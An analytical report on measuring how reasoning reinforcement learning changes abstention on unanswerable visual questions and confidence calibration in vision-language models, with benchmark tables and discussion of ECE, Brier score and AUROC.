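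The direct mode is closer to what users experience, since few people ask a model whether a question is answerable before asking it. The judgment mode measures whether the model can recognize that a question is unanswerable. Running both modes before and after reasoning RL would help a developer find the cause of a decline in abstention. If direct abstention falls but performance in the judgment mode stays the same, the training has probably changed the model's habits without reducing its ability to spot missing evidence.

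Madhusudhan and colleagues tried several prompts between these extremes on MM-AQA with three models. One asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another added a warning that told the model the writer would face prison and a fine if it made mistakes, and that it should say "I Don't Know" if unsure. The first three result columns below give abstention recall. The last shows how often the models answered answerable questions correctly without and with the warning, counting abstentions as incorrect.

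| Model and source of questions | Plain prompt | Step-by-step | Plain with warning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exam | 1.2% | 1.6% | 41.7% | 60.7% → 59.7% |
| GPT-5, exam | 4.9% | 4.8% | 37.2% | 68.3% → 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, exam | 4.0% | 2.8% | 18.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0% | 15.7% | 71.2% | 67.3% → 64.6% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0% | 0.6% | 53.5% | 62.9% → 61.2% |
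| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, documents | 3.6% | 4.8% | 37.9% | 58.2% → 59.8% |

Asking for reasoning about the evidence made a large difference, while asking only for reasoning made almost none. When the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer, it abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable exam questions and still got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. The same prompt hurt accuracy more on documents, where abstention recall reached 82.8% but correct answers fell to 46.4%.

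The position of an instruction affects how often a model refuses, and the better position varies by model. Suresh and colleagues took 900 MoHoBench questions and added an instruction to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence. Putting the instruction before the question raised the refusal rate from 14% to 41% for InternVL3-2B, from 27% to 65% for InternVL3-8B, and from 35% to 65% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Moving it after the question lowered the rate by about 8 points for both InternVL3 models and raised it by 15 points for Qwen. Because every MoHoBench question is unanswerable, these figures don't measure whether the instruction also led the models to refuse questions they should have answered.

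Moving the instruction also changed individual outcomes in ways the averages don't show. Across the three models and three instructions, it flipped between 14% and 24% of outcomes from answer to refusal or back. With the instruction to refuse only unsafe requests, 15% of Qwen's outcomes flipped, but its overall refusal rate changed by less than one point because nearly as many questions flipped one way as the other.

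If the model samples its words at random, as it did in the main MoHoBench evaluation, some outcomes would flip even with the same prompt. Running the identical prompt twice is therefore useful for seeing how many outcomes change by chance. A comparison of two models should also use at least a plain prompt and one that offers abstention, with the same wording in the same place for both models.

### Labelling the responses

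Someone then has to decide which replies count as abstentions. These are some possible replies to the question about when the milk expires:

| Reply | Label | Counts as abstention? |
|---|---|---|
| "14 March." | Attempt | No |
| "The side with the date is facing away." | Abstention, correct reason | Yes |
| "There is no milk in this photo." | Abstention, wrong reason | Yes, but flag it |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | Refusal without a reason | Report separately |
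| "I can't see the date, but it's probably March." | Mixed | No, but flag it |

Madhusudhan and colleagues searched each reply for phrases that signal abstention. This takes almost no compute and works well if the prompt specifies the wording, such as "I Don't Know". It can misclassify free-form replies, because "I can't see the date" also appears in the mixed reply.

Most other teams use a language model as a judge, so their results depend on the judge's instructions. Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini count indirect replies as refusals, including ones that call the question complex and never commit to an answer. The judge used by He and Chen decides whether the reply refuses because the image doesn't provide enough evidence. Under that rule, a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" should count as an attempt. The rule is less clear about "There is no cat", the right reply to the cat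 question, which corrects the question without quite refusing to answer it. A tester should settle such cases in the judge's instructions and then check a sample of its decisions by hand.

On a sample of MoHoBench replies, people agreed with the automatic scoring 91.43% of the time. That agreement is respectable, but a judge that mislabels several percent of replies could badly distort the result for a model that abstains on only 11% of questions.

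Testers should count mixed replies separately. Suresh and colleagues flagged them in 1% to 9% of responses from their unmodified models, depending on the model and prompt, and in up to 33% after some kinds of fine-tuning meant to increase refusal. Counting all of those as abstentions would make the fine-tuning look more effective than it was.

A model can also abstain for the wrong reason. In an example from He and Chen, a distant billboard is visible but too blurred to read. A 3-billion-parameter model, made to judge the evidence before answering, correctly classified the question as unanswerable, but its explanation was that the image contained no information about such a billboard. A user who believed this would not know to take a closer photo. Wrong reasons seem to be common. On TUBench, Gemini-1.5-Pro correctly judged whether a question was answerable 69.2% of the time, but when He and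 colleagues read its explanations, both the answer and the explanation were correct in only 41% of cases. To catch this automatically, He and Chen gave a second judge a reference explanation and credited an abstention only if it named the right missing evidence.

When a request has several parts, one label per reply isn't enough, and a tester needs to label each part separately. If someone asks what colour the kettle is and when the milk expires, the best reply is that the kettle is red and the date isn't visible. A model that refuses the whole request withholds an answer it could have given. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) introduces KoNA, a benchmark of 3,100 cases that tests how models handle such requests. Each case has a single request that the model should decline or correct, a compound request that combines the same problem with something answerable, and a fully answerable request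 for comparison. The VLMs tested failed more often on the compound requests.

### Reporting both kinds of error

A high abstention recall is easy to get by refusing everything. Suppose four models each face 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions:

| | Always answers | Always refuses | Refuses at random | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstains | 0 | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Unanswerable: answers | 100 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
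| Answerable: correct | 70 | 0 | 35 | 68 |
| Answerable: wrong | 30 | 0 | 15 | 22 |
| Answerable: abstains | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| **Abstention recall** | 0% | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| **Answerable recall** | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The model that always refuses is useless, but it has perfect abstention recall and would have the highest refusal rate on MoHoBench, which has no answerable questions. Its answerable recall of 0% reveals the problem. The sum of the two recalls also helps show whether a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It is 100% for each of the first three models, which cannot, and 160% for the selective model.

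Combined scores can mislead by rewarding a model that always refuses. If a tester gives one point for each correct answer and each correct abstention, the model that always refuses scores 100 out of 200 and the one that always answers scores 70. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, has a similar flaw. Precision here is the share of a model's abstentions that are correct. The model that always refuses has 50% precision and 100% recall, so its F1 is 67%. The selective model's F1 is only 11 points higher, at 78%.

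Published results include a model that scored a high F1 while calling most problems unanswerable. On the geometry part of TUBench, He and Chen list an F1 of 64.2% for the old open model LLaVA-v1.5-13B and 19.5% for GPT-4o. But LLaVA was less accurate at telling answerable from unanswerable problems, at 51.8% compared with GPT-4o's 55.1%. LLaVA's F1 and accuracy together imply that it called about 85% of the problems unanswerable.

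Even strong models can over-abstain severely, declining many questions that have answers. Madhusudhan and colleagues added a second copy of the model as a verifier, which could approve the first copy's answer or replace it with "I Don't Know". With Sonnet 4.5 and a plain prompt, this raised abstention recall on the exam questions from 1.2% to 82.9%. But correct answers fell from 60.7% to 38.2%, and judging from the published rates, the pair declined about half of the answerable questions. With the severe warning and no verifier, Sonnet 4.5 declined only about 5% of the answerable questions and GPT-5 about 11%.

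The report should also include the number of correct answers, because answerable recall only counts attempts. The selective model in the example attempts 90 answerable questions and gets 22 wrong. Without the number of correct answers, a developer couldn't tell whether training had made a model answer more often or more accurately.

Results by cause are often more useful than an average. Madhusudhan and colleagues broke down Sonnet 4.5's results with the severe warning and step-by-step reasoning:

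| Source | What the alteration did | Questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Masked or cropped the image | 80 | 26.2% |
| Exam | Blurred, darkened or barred the image | 60 | 43.3% |
| Exam | Made the question ambiguous or contradictory | 48 | 45.8% |
| Exam | Asked for something the image can't show | 65 | 78.5% |
| Documents | Added a contradictory note | 85 | 37.6% |
| Documents | Asked beyond the document's scope | 54 | 64.8% |
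| Documents | Corrupted numbers or tables | 196 | 71.4% |
| Documents | Hid or blurred the evidence | 354 | 86.4% |

Their explanation is that the model abstains when the problem is obvious, as with a missing page, but tries to recover an answer when damaged evidence remains, as with a partly masked diagram. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in MoHoBench, where refusal rates generally fell after they added random noise to images. They suggest that the model could still make out enough of the image to attempt an answer. The low figure for contradictory notes is harder to interpret, since trusting the document over the note may be the right response. The smaller groups also have margins of error of 10 to 14 points either way.

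Abstention on VAD-R varies just as much by question type. In the direct mode, Qwen2.5-VL-3B abstained on two thirds of the unanswerable questions about where things were, but on none of the unanswerable counting questions. No untrained model abstained on more than 13% of the counting questions, which make up 42% of the test. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on how many counting questions the test includes.

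Small test sets limit what a comparison can detect. VAD-R's test portion has only 150 unanswerable questions, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstention recall of 18.5% has a margin of error of about 6 points. If recall fell to 12% after reasoning RL, comparing the two percentages alone would not show whether the change was real. Running both versions on the same questions and counting how many switch from abstaining to answering, and how many switch back, is more sensitive. Questions about the same image also tend to succeed or fail together, so Suresh and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole images, with all their questions, instead of treating each question as independent.

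## Comparing abstention before and after reasoning RL

The best way to find out whether reasoning RL makes a VLM abstain less is to train one and test it before and after. Comparing models from different developers isn't enough, because they differ in much more than the RL. A good experiment would start from one checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, and train two new versions from it:

| Version | Further training |
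|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | None |
| RL version | Reasoning RL with an outcome reward, on visual questions that all have answers |
| Supervised control | Fine-tuning on the same questions, with correct responses to imitate |

A researcher would then give all three versions the same answerable and unanswerable questions, with the same prompts.

Suppose abstention recall is 30% for the starting checkpoint, 20% for the supervised control and 12% for the RL version. Recall fell by 18 points after RL, but it also fell by 10 points after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, so only 8 points are specific to RL. Without the control, a developer might redesign the reward when the training questions were the bigger problem.

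The control should probably be trained to imitate correct responses from the starting checkpoint. Its training examples would then roughly match the style and length of the RL version's reasoning at the start of training, so differences in format would be less likely to explain the result.

### Why the control matters

Training on nothing but answerable questions can teach a model to guess without any RL. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show why for ordinary supervised training. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it and answers from the question alone. The difference between their training losses is

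$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where $A$ is the answer, $V$ the image, $Q$ the question and $H$ the remaining uncertainty. In other words, ignoring the image costs a model only as much as the image would have told it beyond the question. If the question is "What colour is the milk?", the answer is nearly always white, so looking at the photo barely lowers the loss. And if the training data never include a blank photo, nothing in the loss discourages the model from answering "white" when the photo is blank.

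An outcome reward has the same gap, because a correct answer guessed from the question alone earns the full reward. A fall in abstention after RL could therefore come from the questions, the reward or both.

Released VLMs often respond as if they had valid visual evidence when they don't. When Ahmed and colleagues gave ten of them blank or wrong images, this happened between 45% and 88% of the time. The study didn't compare models with and without reasoning RL, so it can't show whether RL makes this worse.

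Its test set does offer a good way to match answerable and unanswerable images. Each of 1,000 questions appears with its correct image, an all-black image, a wrong image from the same domain (another chest X-ray, for example) and an image from a different domain. Because the wording is identical in all four cases, a model can't use it to tell which are unanswerable. The black image is easy to recognize as unanswerable, so the wrong image from the same domain is a more demanding test. It is also the hardest to label. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 with black images.

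The choice of prompt also affects the comparison. In He and Chen's tests without a hint, Qwen2.5-VL-3B abstained on only about 20 of 150 unanswerable questions, and 16 of those were among the 24 questions about location. A before-and-after test of this model with the plain prompt would therefore depend mostly on those 24 questions. When asked whether each question was answerable, the model rejected 68.0% of the unanswerable ones, so this second prompt would leave more room for a decline.

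### Evidence from text models

Published VLM studies don't seem to compare abstention in the same model before and after training with an outcome reward, so their evidence on the effect of reasoning RL is indirect. They either measure something else or compare models that differ in more than RL. The remaining evidence comes from text models and applies to VLMs only by analogy.

The evidence closest in design comes from text models. The Hallucination Tax study tested the same four models before and after RL, and all four abstained on fewer unanswerable questions afterwards. This is a good reason to expect abstention to fall in VLMs too, but the study did not test them.

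Comparisons across many text models are less conclusive. Liang and colleagues found that larger models, RL-tuned models, and stronger reasoning models weren't consistently better at abstaining. This doesn't show that RL made abstention worse, and the models also differed in ways other than RL training.

Madhusudhan and colleagues say their experiments with images corroborate two findings they attribute to a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, that reasoning fine-tuning degrades abstention and that model size has almost no effect on it. For fine-tuning, that claim seems too strong, because they tested three finished VLMs and no earlier checkpoint of any of them. Their experiments do show that prompting for step-by-step reasoning barely changes abstention, but prompting is a different intervention from RL.

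### More Thinking, Less Seeing

The most relevant comparison of VLMs measures hallucination. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight open reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. Curr-ReFT and LLM-R1 have 3 billion parameters, and the other six (Vision-R1, ThinkLite-VL, R1-OneVision, MM-R1, MM-Eureka and OpenVLThinker) have 7 billion.

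The test used five benchmarks of visual perception. MMVP, MMEval-Pro and VMCBench are multiple-choice, while Bingo and MMHAL call for open-ended answers. Higher scores are better on all five:

| Benchmark | 3B original | 3B reasoning models | 7B original | 7B reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 36.0 | 24.0 and 28.7 | 47.3 | 43.0 to 47.0 |
| MMEval-Pro | 77.6 | 73.0 and 76.0 | 84.5 | 69.4 to 83.4 |
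| VMCBench | 67.8 | 60.2 and 66.9 | 76.0 | 65.2 to 74.8 |
| Bingo | 3.64 | 3.52 and 3.58 | 3.70 | 3.30 to 3.69 |
| MMHAL | 3.33 | 2.27 and 2.78 | 3.50 | 3.00 at the lowest |

The original model scored highest on every benchmark at both sizes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning approach itself causes the decline, whatever the model's size. The consistency of the decline supports this conclusion, but the spread among the 7-billion-parameter models suggests that the training recipe also matters a great deal. The best of them lost 0.3 points on MMVP and 0.01 on Bingo, which could easily be noise, while the worst lost 15 points on MMEval-Pro.

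When the models are grouped by training method, the original models did best on four of the benchmarks, models trained only with RL came next, and models that had supervised fine-tuning before RL did worst. This could mean that RL hurts performance somewhat and supervised fine-tuning hurts it more. It could also reflect differences in data and settings between the projects.

The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern. Liu and colleagues measured how well models balance reasoning and perception by varying how long the models reasoned and combining the scores into a single number from 0 to 1. LLM-R1, trained on over 60,000 visual examples, and R1-OneVision, trained on about 150,000, both scored only 0.46, while MM-R1 did well after training on just 6,000 mathematics examples.

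Liu and colleagues call their conclusions about training data observational, because they relied on public documentation and didn't retrain any models. All the models were built on Qwen2.5-VL, so other VLMs might respond differently.

### Why hallucination and abstention can come apart

One of the paper's examples is a photo of a baseball game in which the ball isn't visible. The original Qwen2.5-VL correctly answers no when asked whether there is a sports ball in the image. R1-OneVision answers yes, reasoning that baseball games involve a ball.

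This is a hallucination, but the question is answerable, and the answer is "no". Abstention would be the right response if someone asked what colour the ball is. A model that hallucinates the ball will probably name a colour, so more hallucination of this kind should mean less abstention on false-premise questions. Liu and colleagues didn't ask such questions, so the size of the drop is unknown.

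Other hallucinations have little to do with abstention. In another example, a reasoning model counts three people on a beach where there are four. A model that makes more errors like this has become worse at counting, but it may still decline to give the milk's expiry date when the date is out of view. A model could also start inventing expiry dates while its scores on all five benchmarks stay the same, because those benchmarks contain only answerable questions.

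Multiple-choice scoring normally counts a reply of "I can't tell" as wrong because it matches none of the options. If reasoning RL made a model more cautious, its accuracy on MMVP could fall for that reason alone. The paper's examples suggest that this isn't the main explanation, but the accuracy scores can't rule it out.

### Other differences between the models

Reasoning models usually differ from the models they were trained from in at least four ways that could affect abstention even if the outcome reward had no effect.

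**Cold-start data.** Many developers fine-tune a model on written examples of reasoning before RL begins, which is often called a cold start. The form of such examples can change abstention drastically. He and Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and changed only the style of the responses it learned to imitate:

| Style of response | Abstention recall | Answerable recall |
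|---|---|---|
| Short, without reasoning | 28.0% | 98.0% |
| Short, with reasoning | 73.3% | 81.3% |
| Detailed, without reasoning | 63.3% | 92.0% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 65.3% | 88.0% |

Abstention recall varied by 45 points without any RL. The result also suggests that writing out reasoning does not necessarily make a model guess. Adding reasoning to short responses sharply raised abstention recall, although the model also declined more answerable questions. But these examples included abstentions, and a cold-start set in which every example ends in an answer could have the opposite effect.

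The checkpoint saved just after the cold start is a much better baseline for measuring the effect of RL on a "thinking" VLM than the released "instruct" version. Developers often train the thinking and instruct versions on different supervised data, so RL may not be the only difference between them.

**Required answer tags.** Reasoning models usually have to put a final answer between special tags, which encourages them to answer rather than abstain. The original model can reply in free text, which makes it easy to say that something isn't visible.

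In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reasoning model is shown a photo of a juice stall and asked whether there is a cup in the image. The model writes that no cups are directly visible but that a juice stall would probably have some, and it answers yes. Someone who read only the tagged answer would see a confident error and miss that the model had inferred the cup from context.

To make the comparison fair, a tester can require the same answer tags from both versions of the model, tell both that they may abstain inside the tags, and run both again without tags. If the versions differ only when tags are required, the format is the likely cause.

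**Longer outputs.** A model may rely less on the image as its reasoning gets longer. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by interrupting three reasoning VLMs at commas, full stops and line breaks and asking for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose during the early reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak.

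They also used GPT-5 to sort the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1. About 55% were perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33% were logic errors. For 32% of the perception errors, the model would have given the right answer if stopped earlier.

That 32% is a generous estimate because Tian and colleagues counted an error as recoverable if the model was right at any earlier stopping point, and with several tries it could be right by luck. With random, independent guesses among four options, ten tries would include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. Showing the image again at intervals during the reasoning raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over normal reasoning, which is better evidence that the models lose track of the image.

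Liu and colleagues adjusted the length of reasoning in five models and found that moderate lengths usually worked best. Leaving the reasoning section empty made the models worse at both perception and reasoning.

None of these experiments measured abstention, and it isn't obvious whether longer reasoning would increase or decrease it. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to recognize that the date is missing, but also to justify a made-up one.

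Reasoning length may also be part of how RL changes a model, so it is better to report abstention both at each version's natural length and with the lengths matched. If RL lowers abstention only at the natural lengths, the change in length is probably responsible. Reasoning can become shorter as well as longer during RL. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which VLMs' reasoning shortened as their accuracy improved.

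A reasoning model often comes with a recommended prompt that the original model never had, and small additions to a prompt can change abstention more than training might. When Madhusudhan and colleagues asked three VLMs to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 along with each answer, abstention recall on the unanswerable exam questions rose from 1.2% with the plain prompt to 26.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 4.9% to 39.0% for GPT-5, and from 4.0% to 8.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Part of the increase may come from scoring, since a tester can treat an answer with a low rating as an abstention.

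If a tester gave the original model a plain prompt and the RL version a prompt that asks for a confidence rating, the RL version might appear to abstain more even if training had made it worse at abstaining. A full comparison tests all three versions with both prompts, which takes six runs.

### Current frontier models

Outside researchers can't run this before-and-after comparison on the leading commercial models, because developers don't normally release the checkpoints from before RL.

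He and Chen's results show that failure to abstain was already severe without reasoning RL. With no hint, the two versions of LLaVA-v1.5 they tested, which date from 2023, before reasoning RL became common, abstained on 0.7% and 0% of the unanswerable questions. The much newer Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on 22.0% and 22.5%. This increase doesn't fit the idea that RL steadily erodes abstention, but it is poor evidence that RL helps, since newer models also have better vision and training data.

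*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether reasoning helps frontier models with images. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and the main score estimates how often a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each question in a group four times.

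Most models were tested at a low and a high setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Maths and symbols, low effort | Maths and symbols, high effort | Vision, low effort | Vision, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
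| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 44.7% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |

For most of these models, extra reasoning helped much more with maths and symbols than with vision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained about 41 points on maths and symbols but about 20 on vision. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 14 points lower on vision with more reasoning, though the margins of error are wide because there were only 51 groups of vision questions. Across all 18 models, high effort raised scores by an average of 29.7 points on logical deduction but only 1.9 points on counting objects.

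Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, found a similar pattern in 8,573 failed attempts. Perception caused 53% of those failures, and abstract reasoning only 5%. Another 41% involved inferring things the image doesn't show directly, such as a quantity hidden behind an obstacle. The benchmark rewards good inferences about things out of view, so a model trained to do well on it might become more willing to guess an expiry date it can't see.

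If a model can't tell a smudge from a printed date, more thinking probably won't help it abstain, but it could help with a problem of logic. On questions about whether something happened or exists, high effort raised the average score by 19.6 points. That category is the closest to false-premise questions, but it has only three groups of questions, and some of its questions may not have images.

This evidence is indirect because Kelly and colleagues scored correctness, not abstention. Lowering the reasoning effort also doesn't undo RL, since the model has the same weights at both settings. A model that learned to guess during RL could do so at every level of effort.

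In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question whose details had changed. In only 4% did it decline to give a definite answer. Claude models hedged, by expressing doubt or offering alternatives, in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so the Claude models may hedge more in general.

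## Comparing confidence before and after reasoning RL

Reasoning RL can also change how sure a model sounds, even if the model abstains as often as before. To measure this, a tester asks the model before and after training for an answer and a verbalized confidence, which is the model's stated probability that its answer is correct. The tester then compares each version's stated confidence with how often its answers are right.

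### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, says it is 95% confident every time, and gets 64 right.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

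Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. All 100 answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31.

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer contributes 0.05² and each wrong one 0.95², so the average is about 0.33. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

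**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Every pair ties in this example, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Two other models, which also get 64 questions right, show how the measures can disagree:

| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
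| 64% every time | 0 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.34 | 0.26 | 1 |

The model whose confidence is always 64% has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. The model in the last row has the worst ECE, but discarding every answer with confidence below 90% would remove all its errors. AUROC therefore matters most for turning low confidence into abstention, while ECE matters most to a user who takes the stated confidence at face value.

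### Why an outcome reward ignores confidence

An outcome reward does not depend on the model's confidence, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, so it penalizes a confident error no more than an unsure one. If two rollouts misread the kitchen clock, one with 99% confidence and the other with 20%, both score 0 and get the same negative advantage. Two correct rollouts also get equal advantages, whatever their confidence.

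Despite this indifference, the stated confidence can change during training, because GRPO reinforces the tokens that state it along with the rest of the rollout. If most correct rollouts in a group happen to contain "100%", the update makes "100%" more likely. When the confidence comes after the answer, it can't affect the reward, so these effects should cancel out on average. But chance can still make one number more common. The model then samples that number more often, and GRPO reinforces it more often, until the others hardly appear. Models tend to favor high numbers at the start, so the number that comes to dominate is likely to be high. None of the studies below tested this explanation, but it would fit the first one's findings.

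### Two medical models before and after GRPO

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Separating Capability from Confidence*. They trained two small open VLMs, Qwen3-VL-2B and the medical model MedGemma 1.5 4B, on 4,919 questions about medical images from the SLAKE dataset. They rewarded correctness and following the required format, but not accurate confidence. They prompted the models for brief reasoning, an answer, and a confidence from 0 to 100.

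Xie and colleagues tested the models on 1,061 other SLAKE questions and 4,584 questions from six other medical datasets. They repeated the training with three random seeds. Each cell below shows the untrained model's result, followed by the trained models' mean ± standard deviation across the seeds.

| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, SLAKE | 44% → 64% | 0.58 → 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.54 → 0.36 ± 0.01 | 0.52 → 0.37 ± 0.01 |
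| Qwen3-VL-2B, six other sets | 45% → 49% | 0.70 → 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.44 → 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.40 → 0.48 ± 0.05 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B, SLAKE | 48% → 68% | 0.62 → 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.43 → 0.23 ± 0.10 | 0.43 → 0.28 ± 0.05 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B, six other sets | 49% → 59% | 0.59 → 0.50 ± 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.29 ± 0.14 | 0.38 → 0.33 ± 0.08 |

In all four comparisons, accuracy rose and AUROC fell to near chance. The AUROC drop for Qwen on SLAKE is smaller than the spread between seeds, so it could be noise. The other three drops are much larger than the spread.

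The AUROC was low because the trained models' confidence had almost stopped varying. In the one seed that Xie and colleagues audited, Qwen output 100% confidence for 1,060 of the 1,061 SLAKE questions, and MedGemma did so for all of them. MedGemma's confidence seems to have settled somewhat lower in its other seeds, because a constant 100% would have given an average ECE of about 0.32 instead of 0.23.

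Yet ECE improved in three of the four comparisons. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. Qwen got 36% of the SLAKE questions wrong after training, and its ECE was 0.36. ECE fell because the model made fewer errors, but its stated confidence could no longer help identify the remaining errors.

The reverse happened on one of the six other datasets, ReXVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. After training on SLAKE, Qwen's accuracy on ReXVQA dropped from 49% to 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. Its ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.64 because its confidence stayed high while its answers got worse. A developer who checked ECE only on questions like those in the training set would have seen only an improvement.

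Xie and colleagues also tested whether confidence depends on the image. They replaced each image with a real one for which the same question has a different answer, then looked at cases where the model was right about the first image and wrong about the second. Their score is the share of these cases in which confidence fell, with ties counting as half, so a constant confidence would score 0.5. Qwen's score fell from 0.59 to 0.52 on SLAKE, and from 0.78 to 0.53 on the three other datasets that had suitable pairs. The initial 0.78 is uncertain because one of those datasets has only 64 questions.

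The comparison has a flaw that probably exaggerates the drop in AUROC. For the untrained models, Xie and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible confidence values. For the trained models, they used the number the model wrote. Probabilities can separate two answers for which the model would write the same number, which gives the untrained models an advantage in AUROC.

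Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They showed the trained models their own answers, asked whether each was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence. The AUROC for Qwen was 0.61 on SLAKE and 0.56 on the other datasets, and for MedGemma 0.57 and 0.59. By this measure, only Qwen on the other datasets shows a large drop from the untrained model. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the question is different, but it suggests that training damaged the models' stated confidence more than their ability to recognize correct answers. Xie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because they could still predict errors from the models' internal states (a later section covers how).

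The study also provides little evidence about larger models or longer reasoning. Both models are among the smallest that most of this research covers, and both gave short answers, with Qwen's responses limited to 256 tokens. The training also omitted the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. That penalty might have slowed the collapse of stated confidence onto one value.

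### How overconfident models are before RL

Many VLMs are badly overconfident even without reasoning RL. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked a range of open and commercial models for their confidence on visual questions. On MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 25% right with an ECE of 0.66, so its average stated confidence must have been around 90%. The 72-billion-parameter version, about ten times larger, got 41% right and still had an ECE of 0.58.

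A model's stated confidence can also have little connection to its reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in the reasoning of Qwen3-VL-4B and found at least one in 22.5% of responses. They measured the model's confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence that contained it. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, and it did not tend to fall. When they blocked the model from attending to any of its reasoning, its confidence went up.

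Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, give the fullest figures for untrained models, averaged over 13 sets of mostly mathematical and scientific questions:

| Untrained model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |

On these questions, the untrained models' AUROC was already close to 0.5, so RL could not make them much worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They were almost as bad at this as the medical models were after GRPO.

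The ECE figures call for more caution because the paper's text gives 0.204 for the 8B model, while the individual results in its tables average 0.401. Overconfidence alone also can't explain some of those results. On one set of counting questions, the table gives the 8B model an accuracy of 91% and an ECE of 0.332, but at that accuracy overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the ECE. Either some of the figures are wrong or the model gave many correct answers very low confidence.

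RL could appear to improve calibration just by teaching the model to fill in the confidence tag. If a script records a missing confidence as zero, every correct answer without one looks severely underconfident. A before-and-after test should therefore report how often each version gives a valid confidence, and calculate ECE with and without the invalid replies.

Xiao and colleagues also trained versions with plain RL, which rewards only correctness, as one of several baselines for their own method. They show those results in charts and tabulate only the strongest baseline, an RL method that also rewards accurate confidence. For the 4B model, that baseline had an average ECE of 0.167 and, according to the paper, was the best calibrated of the baselines. Plain RL must therefore have had an ECE above 0.167, but it could have been higher or lower than the untrained model's 0.421.

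### Whether RL makes overconfidence worse

The medical study mostly suggests that training failed to fix poor calibration, as measured by ECE, rather than causing it. Both models were badly calibrated before training, and their calibration on SLAKE improved somewhat afterward because they made fewer errors. Average ECE rose only for Qwen on the six other datasets, by less than the spread between seeds, but AUROC did get worse.

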